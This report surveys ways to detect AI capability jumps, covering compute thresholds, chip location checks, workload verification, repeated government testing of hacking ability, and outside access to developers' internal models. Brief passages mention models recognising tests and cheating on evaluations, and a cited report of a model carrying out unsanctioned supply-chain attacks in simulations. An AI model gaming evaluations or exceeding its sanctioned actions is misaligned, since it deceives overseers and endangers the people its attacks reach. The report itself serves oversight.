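Some governments have based rules on training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. An American executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but the government has since revoked it, as *Beyond Training* (2026) notes.

The model in the example is above both thresholds. If the compute needed to match its capabilities falls threefold a year, another developer could match it with less than 10^26 FLOP after about a year and with less than 10^25 after about three. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, this would take six months and 18 months respectively. Neither threshold would then apply to the later model, though it would be just as capable.

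Training budgets keep rising, so a growing number of models exceed any fixed threshold. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably exceed the EU's threshold within months. Epoch AI concluded from its projections that regulators would have to either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

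Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. A regulator that wants to follow only the few most advanced developers should raise it as their budgets grow. A regulator that wants to know about every model that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon should lower it as training becomes more efficient, though the threshold will then also cover a growing number of harmless models. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed regular reviews of the threshold in a study for the European Commission, in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to changing it.

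Lowering the threshold works only while the training it covers is still large enough to detect. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a single consumer graphics chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Monitors could then no longer detect dangerous training by the compute it uses.

### What the hardware does not reveal

A data centre may run experiments, train new models or use existing ones to produce answers for customers, which is called serving or inference. The fans on the roof look the same in each case. An operator can switch the same chips between these tasks, so even a correct count of the chips does not show whether anyone is training a frontier model.

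It is usually easier to find out who owns AI chips than who uses them. AI developers rent much of their capacity from companies such as Amazon and Oracle, often under secret terms. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* gives a wide range for Google DeepMind's capacity at the end of 2025, from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips among its own laboratory, cloud customers and other products. Unlike the location of an underground explosion, the location of a training run may show only who owns the building, not who is training the model.

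A model can also become more capable after training, with no new hardware. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, divide such gains into three kinds. Developers can let a model work on a problem for longer, as in an experiment where a small open model performed about as well as larger reasoning models. They can also give it tools. Google's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to find a previously unknown software vulnerability. Finally, a government can give a model classified data or other restricted assets, and outsiders have almost no way to estimate the effect.

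These gains can be large compared with the thresholds. *Beyond Training* suggests that a capability that normally takes 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model uses more compute on each question. None of the rules it reviews sets requirements for inference.

Longer running time still uses chips, so the total stock of hardware limits how many copies of a model can work at once. But this limit is loosening too. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of hardware could therefore support nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, an increase that counting chips alone would miss.

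### Chip registries and location checks

Most proposals for closer tracking begin with the chips, because a few companies design nearly all of them. A registry would record who owns each chip and where it should be. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends combining a central registry with a technical check on location.

In the most developed version of this check, a server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which replies with a coded proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip cannot be further away than

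distance = (speed of light × round-trip time) / 2

A reply within 6 milliseconds puts the chip within 900 kilometres of the server. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that satellite navigation would not work, because its signals are too weak inside a data centre and easy to fake. A late reply proves very little, since a slow network can cause the same delay as a long distance. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip so that it never replies.

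Base rates would be less of a problem for these checks than for a search for nuclear tests. Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips amount to about 4 per cent of the more than 15 million H100-equivalents it had counted worldwide. If a check flagged 90 per cent of smuggled chips and 1 per cent of the others, about 80 per cent of its alarms would be real, compared with 8 per cent in the rare-event example at the start of this report. Nobody yet knows what the two rates would be in practice.

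In September 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared the available methods in *Tracking AI Chips*. CSET favours pings of this kind, with physical inspections to follow up leads, and wants one body to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after a resale. It expects the system to help enforcement at a "feasible but non-trivial cost" but warns that the system's shortcomings have received too little attention. IAPS had earlier estimated that a software version would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, which may be right for the software but would hardly pay for inspectors.

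The US Chip Security Act would require such a mechanism on exported chips. It passed a House committee in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China. Members of Congress then tried to add it to the annual defence bill. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for a group of chip measures that committee members wanted in that bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

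The industry objects mainly on grounds of feasibility and security. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

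Nvidia has also said that its chips should contain no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, from an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that the bill forbids them. But the passage it quotes only bars reading the bill as requiring a kill switch or similar mechanism, which is weaker than forbidding one. The supporters have a better argument on privacy, since a ping reveals neither the chip's exact position nor the data it is processing.

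Another criticism is that the bill requires too little. It allows the Commerce Department to choose among pings, company certifications and on-site audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the audits need only be "periodic", so an owner who knew the date could move chips before the inspectors arrived. The requirement would also take up to a year to apply. It covers only chips that leave the United States, so outsiders would learn nothing new from it about the largest American sites.

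### Verified workload reports

Other proposals would check what the chips are doing, but they are much less ready than location checks. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a scheme in which the operator of a data centre declares its workloads, and an inspector's equipment records all network traffic in and out as hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from data. It changes if the data changes, but nobody can read the data back from it. If the inspector later asks for proof, the operator has to show that the declared work matches the recorded traffic. Hashing protects trade secrets during normal operation, though the operator would have to disclose something to pass a check.

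Researchers are also trying to recognise workloads by their electrical signature. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) measured the current that a chip drew during training, inference and other work, including training hidden within declared inference. All the measurements came from one type of chip, the H200, on specially instrumented equipment. A data centre contains many thousands of chips of several types, and its operator may have a reason to disguise the signal. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) raises the same difficulty for software that classifies workloads. It also discusses letting inspectors review training data, which would expose some of a developer's most valuable secrets.

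All of these methods apply only to chips that the inspectors know about. *Fingerprinting* does not cover undeclared hardware, so somebody would have to search for secret data centres separately. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would search for them using chip sales records, satellite photographs and electricity data, and would bring large numbers of chips together in monitored facilities. It even discusses sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter, because smelters use so much electricity that a data centre inside one might not stand out. No government has adopted a system like this.

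### Capability or the means to produce it

Hardware tracking can detect the means of producing AI capability but not the capability itself, and the two are only loosely linked. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch. At 40 per cent utilisation, it could still deliver nearly 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, more than the training run in the example.

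The absence of hardware is more informative than its presence, because a country with few chips and no large data centres is unlikely to have trained a frontier model from scratch, whatever its government announces. It might still have stolen or downloaded one. Adapting an existing model typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Computing on that scale would be very hard to detect.

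AFOAT-1's krypton-85 measurements had a similar limitation, since they could reveal plutonium production but not a working bomb. A new AI data centre is a good reason to look more closely at its users, but finding out what they have built requires testing the models or seeing the developer's records.

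## Repeated testing of AI models by governments and independent evaluators

The most direct way to find out what an AI model can do is to give it tasks and count how many it completes. Several organisations do this with most important new models and reuse some of the tasks, so that scores can be compared over time. These scores are the closest thing AI has to regular instrument readings, and they have already shown at least one sharp rise in ability. However, the tests become too easy within months, and the testers see unreleased models only when a developer invites them.

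### Who tests, and with whose consent

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government's science department, has tracked the hacking ability of frontier models since 2023. It has 96 narrow tasks that each require a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. It also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model must carry out a whole attack. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes one range, The Last Ones, as a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

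The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In autumn 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, presumably because President Trump had ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center's job as signing voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests for risks such as hacking and chemical weapons. The center also tests foreign models. Its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model released in November 2025, covered software engineering, science and mathematics as well as hacking.

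Three private organisations publish broader measures. METR, a non-profit evaluator, estimates the length of tasks that models can complete. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one index. Artificial Analysis, a commercial testing firm, publishes an Intelligence Index that companies use to compare models.

| Evaluator | What it measures | Which models | Time from release to results |
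|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Mainly hacking, in the published series | Released models, and unreleased ones by invitation | 7 days for Kimi K3; longer for some other tests |
| CAISI | Hacking, chemistry, software, science, mathematics | The same, through voluntary agreements | 7 days for Kimi K3, jointly with AISI |
| METR | Length of task completed | Mostly released models | No fixed schedule |
| Epoch AI | Index of many benchmarks | Mostly released models | No fixed schedule |
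| Artificial Analysis | Index of general ability | Mostly released models | Within two days for Kimi K3.1 Pro |

These evaluators don't need permission to test a released model, because anyone can pay to use it. If the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can also download it and run it privately. But the public version of a closed model usually has safeguards that block requests for help with hacking. Even after release, testers need the developer to switch these off before they can measure the model's full ability.

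That cooperation is voluntary. The Next Web reported that CAISI has agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and AISI announced a collaboration with Microsoft in May 2026. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that the White House was still urging Meta to submit its models in June. On 29 September, the heads or presidents of six companies, including Meta, signed an accord with Trump agreeing to have outside auditors or evaluators. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. The auditors or evaluators would also be checking whether a company's own controls work, rather than measuring what its models can do.

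Evaluators do most of their testing in response to new models, rather than on a fixed schedule. Tests that a computer can run and score by itself give the fastest results. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, and Artificial Analysis had scored it by the following day, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Two government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, took a week to assess its predecessor, Kimi K3, and worked that quickly by running only a few tests. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), appeared on 23 July, four days before the planned release of the weights.

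### The executive order of June 2026

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models are above it.

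Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. A developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The 30 days therefore end when the first partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order sets no minimum period of access. It also states that the section does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models.

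The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives 1 August as the deadline for the framework. On 3 August, the White House said it had finished on time but would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) adds that the companies at a White House meeting agreed to the arrangement.

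The government shares the details of the framework only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government that month. The government then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many models the NSA has tested or whether any has crossed the threshold.

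Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because developers could train their models to do well or badly on a published test, and a detailed hacking test may itself be useful to hackers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a narrower complaint, that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside experts to catch its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which already do classified work for the Defense Department, assess the evaluation standards while government agencies keep the final decision. That would add time and cost, but would let someone outside the NSA check the measurements without making them public.

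### Two measures of progress

METR's measure, the task horizon, starts with how long a human expert would take to complete each task. A model tends to succeed less often as tasks get longer. One simple curve that describes this is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the human time for the task and k sets how steeply success falls. The horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Suppose h is 8 hours and k is 1. The model then succeeds on 80 per cent of two-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 32-hour tasks. Its "80 per cent horizon" is two hours, a quarter of the 50 per cent one, so a horizon means little without the success rate that goes with it. As *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out, the horizon is also not the time that a model can work unattended.

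Timing human experts is slow and expensive. To project the trend without timing them, *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates each task's difficulty from which models solve it, then converts that difficulty into human time. By this method, frontier models released in 2025 had 50 per cent horizons of about 1 to 2.5 hours, and the horizon doubled about every six months. At 80 per cent success, the doubling time was similar, but even the most recent models in the study were largely limited to tasks of less than an hour.

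AISI applies the same idea to its narrow hacking tasks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives the conditions as 80 per cent reliability and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, measured since late 2024.

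The earlier estimate implies growth by a factor of 2.8 over a year, and the later one implies growth by a factor of 5.9. The two trends differ by a factor of only 1.2 after three months and 2.1 after a year. If a single measurement can be wrong by a factor of two, evaluators need about a year of data to be confident which trend holds, and by then the trend may have changed again.

Large departures from a trend are easier to notice. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says that the models substantially exceeded both of AISI's trends, and that it is unclear whether this represents a new, faster trend. This is probably the best example so far of repeated testing detecting a capability jump, which AISI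 could recognise because it had earlier results for comparison.

### What can happen between two tests

If a capability doubles every D months and evaluators test it every T months, then just before the next test it can have grown unseen by a factor of

2^(T/D)

With a doubling time of 4 months and a test every 3 months, the factor is 2^0.75, or about 1.7. The table includes AISI's two estimates for hacking tasks and a faster rate for comparison.

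| Doubling time | Tested monthly | Every 3 months | Every 6 months | Yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 4.7 months | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 5.9 |
| 4 months | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 2 months | 1.4 | 2.8 | 8 | 64 |

A government can also set its testing interval by deciding how much growth it is willing to miss between tests. To keep that growth within a factor of g, it has to test at least every D × log₂(g) months, where D is the doubling time in months. For growth of 50 per cent (g = 1.5), this means testing every 4.7 months if the doubling time is 8 months, and every 2.7 months if the doubling time is 4.7 months.

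Delays in publication add to the gap. With a 4-month doubling time, a test every 3 months and a month to publish, the latest public result can be out of date by a factor of 2. If developers also use their models internally for 2 months before release, the factor rises to 2.8, and testing more often does not reduce this additional delay.

The formula assumes smooth growth, but capability jumps when new models are released. A strong model might appear the day after a quarterly test and bring several months of progress at once. Testing each model on release avoids most of this problem and is roughly what evaluators do. Older models may still be worth retesting at regular intervals, because new tools can make a model more capable after its first test.

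These tests are cheap to run compared with satellites or seismic arrays. One attempt at The Last Ones with a 100-million-token limit cost AISI about $85 for each of two Claude models. The estimate for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro was $1.19 an attempt. The main expense is paying people to keep designing new tests.

### When a test becomes too easy

A test is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it. By July 2026 the most capable American models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, and four released closed models had finished the whole attack at least once. The simulated network was also easier to attack than many real ones. It had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off security alerts, and its designers had deliberately left a way in.

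AISI's next range, Zero Energy, removed that last advantage. It simulates a company network whose design has been through a security review, with no intentionally planted route for an attacker (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). On 1 December AISI announced that both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it. AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours without human help (Geo News, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). With its safeguards off, it succeeded in all 12 runs (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

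This was a useful finding, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their defences. But Zero Energy can now give only a lower bound on a model's ability, because a much more capable model would also succeed in 12 runs out of 12 and get the same score. Evaluators can still learn a little from a saturated test by recording time and tokens as well as success, since a solution that is faster or uses fewer tokens would show some improvement.

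METR's measure has an upper limit too. In fitting its trend, *The Customer Is the Builder* follows METR's rule of leaving out models whose 50 per cent horizon exceeds 16 hours. METR presumably has too few tasks of that length to place such models reliably. Leaving them out is sensible for fitting a line, but they are the models that anyone watching for a capability jump most wants to measure. A 2,000-hour working year is another seven doublings beyond 16 hours. Tasks in that range are hard to supply, because timing one expert on a 167-hour task takes a month.

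Evaluators can link an old test to a new one by running some of the same models on both. Using this approach, CAISI estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together. On its scale, a gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise an even chance to 91 per cent. The scale can continue after models score near the maximum on an individual test, as long as harder tests are ready by then. Any error in linking one test to the next carries over into later scores.

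### Calibrating the tests

Seismologists can calibrate a station with a mining blast of known size, but nobody has an AI model whose capability is known independently of tests. Evaluators instead time human experts on the same tasks, rerun older models for comparison, and keep part of a test unchanged. AISI compared open and closed models on 70 of its 96 narrow tasks because it had historical results for those 70. It then checked the comparison on all 96, with a limit of 50 million tokens per task, and each open model's closest match among the closed models stayed the same.

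A score also depends on how many tokens and which tools the testers allow. AISI gave each model five attempts at a narrow task and said it had probably underestimated the open models slightly because it had not tuned its set-up for them. Such underestimates are hard to rule out because testers cannot try every set-up in which a model might succeed.

Small samples limit precision as well. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, its true success rate could plausibly have been anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. Even the perfect score on Zero Energy is compatible with a true success rate well below 100 per cent, because a model that succeeds 78 per cent of the time would still complete all 12 runs about one time in 20. The testers placed Kimi K3 on CAISI's scale using a single benchmark of 41 tasks, which is why they gave it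 a wider margin of error than the other models.

Running a test more times does not help if it measures the wrong thing. On AISI's narrow tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, but in The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model already behind the frontier in hacking. AISI could not tell whether models stalled in the range because they lacked hacking skill or because they could not keep to a long plan. Either way, a government that relied on the narrow tasks alone would have overrated DeepSeek V4-Pro's ability to carry out a whole attack. A general index could also mislead, since a model that scores high on short questions may not do well on long, open-ended work.

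Benchmark scores can also rise because developers have trained their models on the questions or very similar ones. For this reason, Scale AI, a company that builds evaluations, kept private the 600 questions in DualChem, a chemistry test it worked on with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that about 30 frontier models averaged around 50 per cent on the test and the best scored about 67 per cent, so it is not yet saturated. Scale has a commercial interest in persuading governments to buy private tests, but NIST made a similar choice for its own evaluation platform, which grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026). However, outside researchers cannot check a private test for bad questions.

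Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and some get good scores without doing the task as intended, a problem CAISI discusses in a post on cheating in evaluations. Keller, Steed and Bergman, writing for CAISI, describe AI measurement as a science that still has to mature. A score is nevertheless good evidence that a model can do what it did in the test, but weaker evidence about what it can do in other work or what it cannot do at all.

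### Which models the testers can reach

Open-weight models are the easiest to test thoroughly, but only after release. AISI compared two Chinese open-weight models with closed American ones. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the narrow tasks as the best closed models from February 2026. On the cyber ranges, it matched a model from November 2025. AISI concluded that open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If hacking ability doubles every 4.7 months, the newer gap means that closed models are 1.8 to 2.8 times as capable at hacking.

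AISI treats this lag as time for defenders to prepare, because once the weights are public, users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. Testing after release cannot prevent this, but evaluators can test a model earlier if the developer offers it online before releasing the weights. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3, though the way it hosted the model restricted which tests AISI and CAISI could run.

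The gap could close quickly. In July, Kimi K3 was still well behind the best American models at hacking, but by October its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's general index, as Franzen reported. That index does not test hacking, so the result does not show that Kimi K3.1 Pro had caught up in that area. The framework under the American executive order reportedly excludes open models, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so testing these models is left to AISI, CAISI and private testers.

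Coverage is also uneven across subjects. The AISI series and the executive order are both about hacking, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its results. A jump in a model's ability to design a pathogen might leave its hacking score unchanged.

Unreleased models are the hardest to cover. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). It was also able to include Claude Mythos Preview in its series, although Anthropic had initially limited the model to a group of partners. Without Mythos Preview, AISI would have had one model above its trends in April instead of two, and less reason to suspect a jump. In such cases, the developer chooses which version the testers see and when. Outsiders cannot tell from test results alone whether the developer has a stronger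 model that it has not submitted.

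## Access to AI developers' internal models and records

A developer can use a new AI model for weeks or months before anyone outside the company can try it. A capability jump would therefore probably appear first in an internal model, which independent testers can examine only by invitation. An observer inside the company, or a law requiring the company to report what it had built, could help outsiders learn of the jump sooner. Early forms of both existed in 2026.

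### Why a jump would appear inside a company first

While a developer trains and tests a model before release, its employees can use the model for their own work. Some models are never released to the public. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the risk report Anthropic published in August 2026 refers to two internal models.

AI companies' best models can help with AI research, which gives the companies a particular reason to use them internally. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems, which speeds up the work. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, an AI system would design and build its successor without human help. Anthropic says it has not reached that point, but a model that outsiders have not yet seen may already be helping to build the next one.

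Employees can also discover a model's new ability without being experts in the subject. Anthropic says a staff member who is not a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The model's first 650 ideas failed. When he asked it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subordinate copies of Claude and found a new lower bound related to the problem.

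Outsiders who study only released models may also misjudge the trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the scores of Anthropic's public models could be read as a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. That reading no longer fits when the internal models are included, and progress looks faster throughout.

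### The ten days before an announcement

In October 2026 AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture in computer science about a problem called 3-SAT. The problem asks whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula holds. A formula with n variables has 2^n possible settings. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every algorithm for 3-SAT would need at least about 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. Many proofs that other problems are hard relied on their hypothesis.

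Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, without human input. The public learned of it ten days later, on 26 October, when Anthropic and OpenAI both announced refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026).

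Those ten days did no obvious harm. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's algorithm is faster than trying every setting only for problems with more than 10^10000 variables, far more than any computer could store. The delay would have been more serious if the model had found a practical way to break encryption. It also took at least ten days to learn what the model could do, since it presumably had the ability before anyone gave it the problem.

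It is unclear whether any government heard about the discovery earlier. The federal framework for reviewing models before release is confidential, so a briefing under it might never have become public. American state laws and EU rules on incident reporting would not have required a briefing, because a mathematical discovery is not a safety incident.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On the day the model found the algorithm, METR, a non-profit evaluator, was already working inside Anthropic. It was studying how much AI had accelerated the company's research, and its job didn't include reporting discoveries as they happened.

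METR's assessment of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on training compute, staff numbers, AI use and benchmark scores, including scores for unreleased models. It also saw internal forecasts for a future model. METR learned when each model had become available to most employees, which let it place models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as public ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) calls this availability date one of the most useful in the assessment.

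This was more access than METR had expected, but Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask for or receive the chance to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's measurements. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing capacity between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped that check midway.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a benchmark index from Epoch AI. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding models from other developers gave 1.4.

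METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the change look larger than it was. Most of the team still concluded, partly from evidence it could not publish, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade, and may not carry over to open-ended work.

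Explaining the acceleration was harder than measuring it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought factors other than AI, such as hiring, had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, but that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. Lorica (2026) rightly calls that figure tentative in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure.

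In informal polls, employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, though it is compatible with a mere doubling of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who works at METR but not on this project, explains why. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. Suppose that each supplied half of the earlier progress. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total:

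0.5 + (3 × 0.5) = 2

Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling output takes about nine times as much labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times, which she raises to roughly ten because the easiest ideas get used up first. Her estimate depends heavily on these assumptions, but it shows that a large change in how fast people work can produce a much smaller change in how fast models improve. An observer should therefore measure the models as well as ask the staff.

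### What the public could not see

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

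METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know where evidence is missing, but they cannot judge whether that evidence supports the conclusion. METR said that much of it had more than one plausible interpretation.

Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and admitted that the redactions made them harder to check. The assessment still changed some people's minds. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz thought people shouldn't have been surprised, because the companies had been describing rapid acceleration for some time. But a company that sells AI has reasons to exaggerate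 its progress and reasons to play it down to regulators. An outsider who has seen the company's data can make its claims more credible, even without publishing the data.

### The August risk report

METR also compared what Anthropic told the public in August with what it wrote privately. In the public risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, and then added, by Brinsa's account, that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

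The wording mattered because a factor of two is an early warning threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own safety rules. According to Cotra's summary of the policy, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the models of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed this threshold.

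In early November, Anthropic said in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its results on 5 November, and Cotra read them as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

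The threshold was difficult to apply. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values above and below two. METR also compared progress with an average over 19 months, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI had much effect. A threshold meant to trigger action would need a fixed baseline, an agreed measure and a rule for uncertain results, so that the company doesn't have to judge for itself whether the threshold has been met.

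### What a standing observer would need

METR's access to Anthropic's models and records varied between reviews. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was based on drafts and other material that Anthropic supplied. For the pilot exercise in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October 2026, was based only on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but made no redactions.

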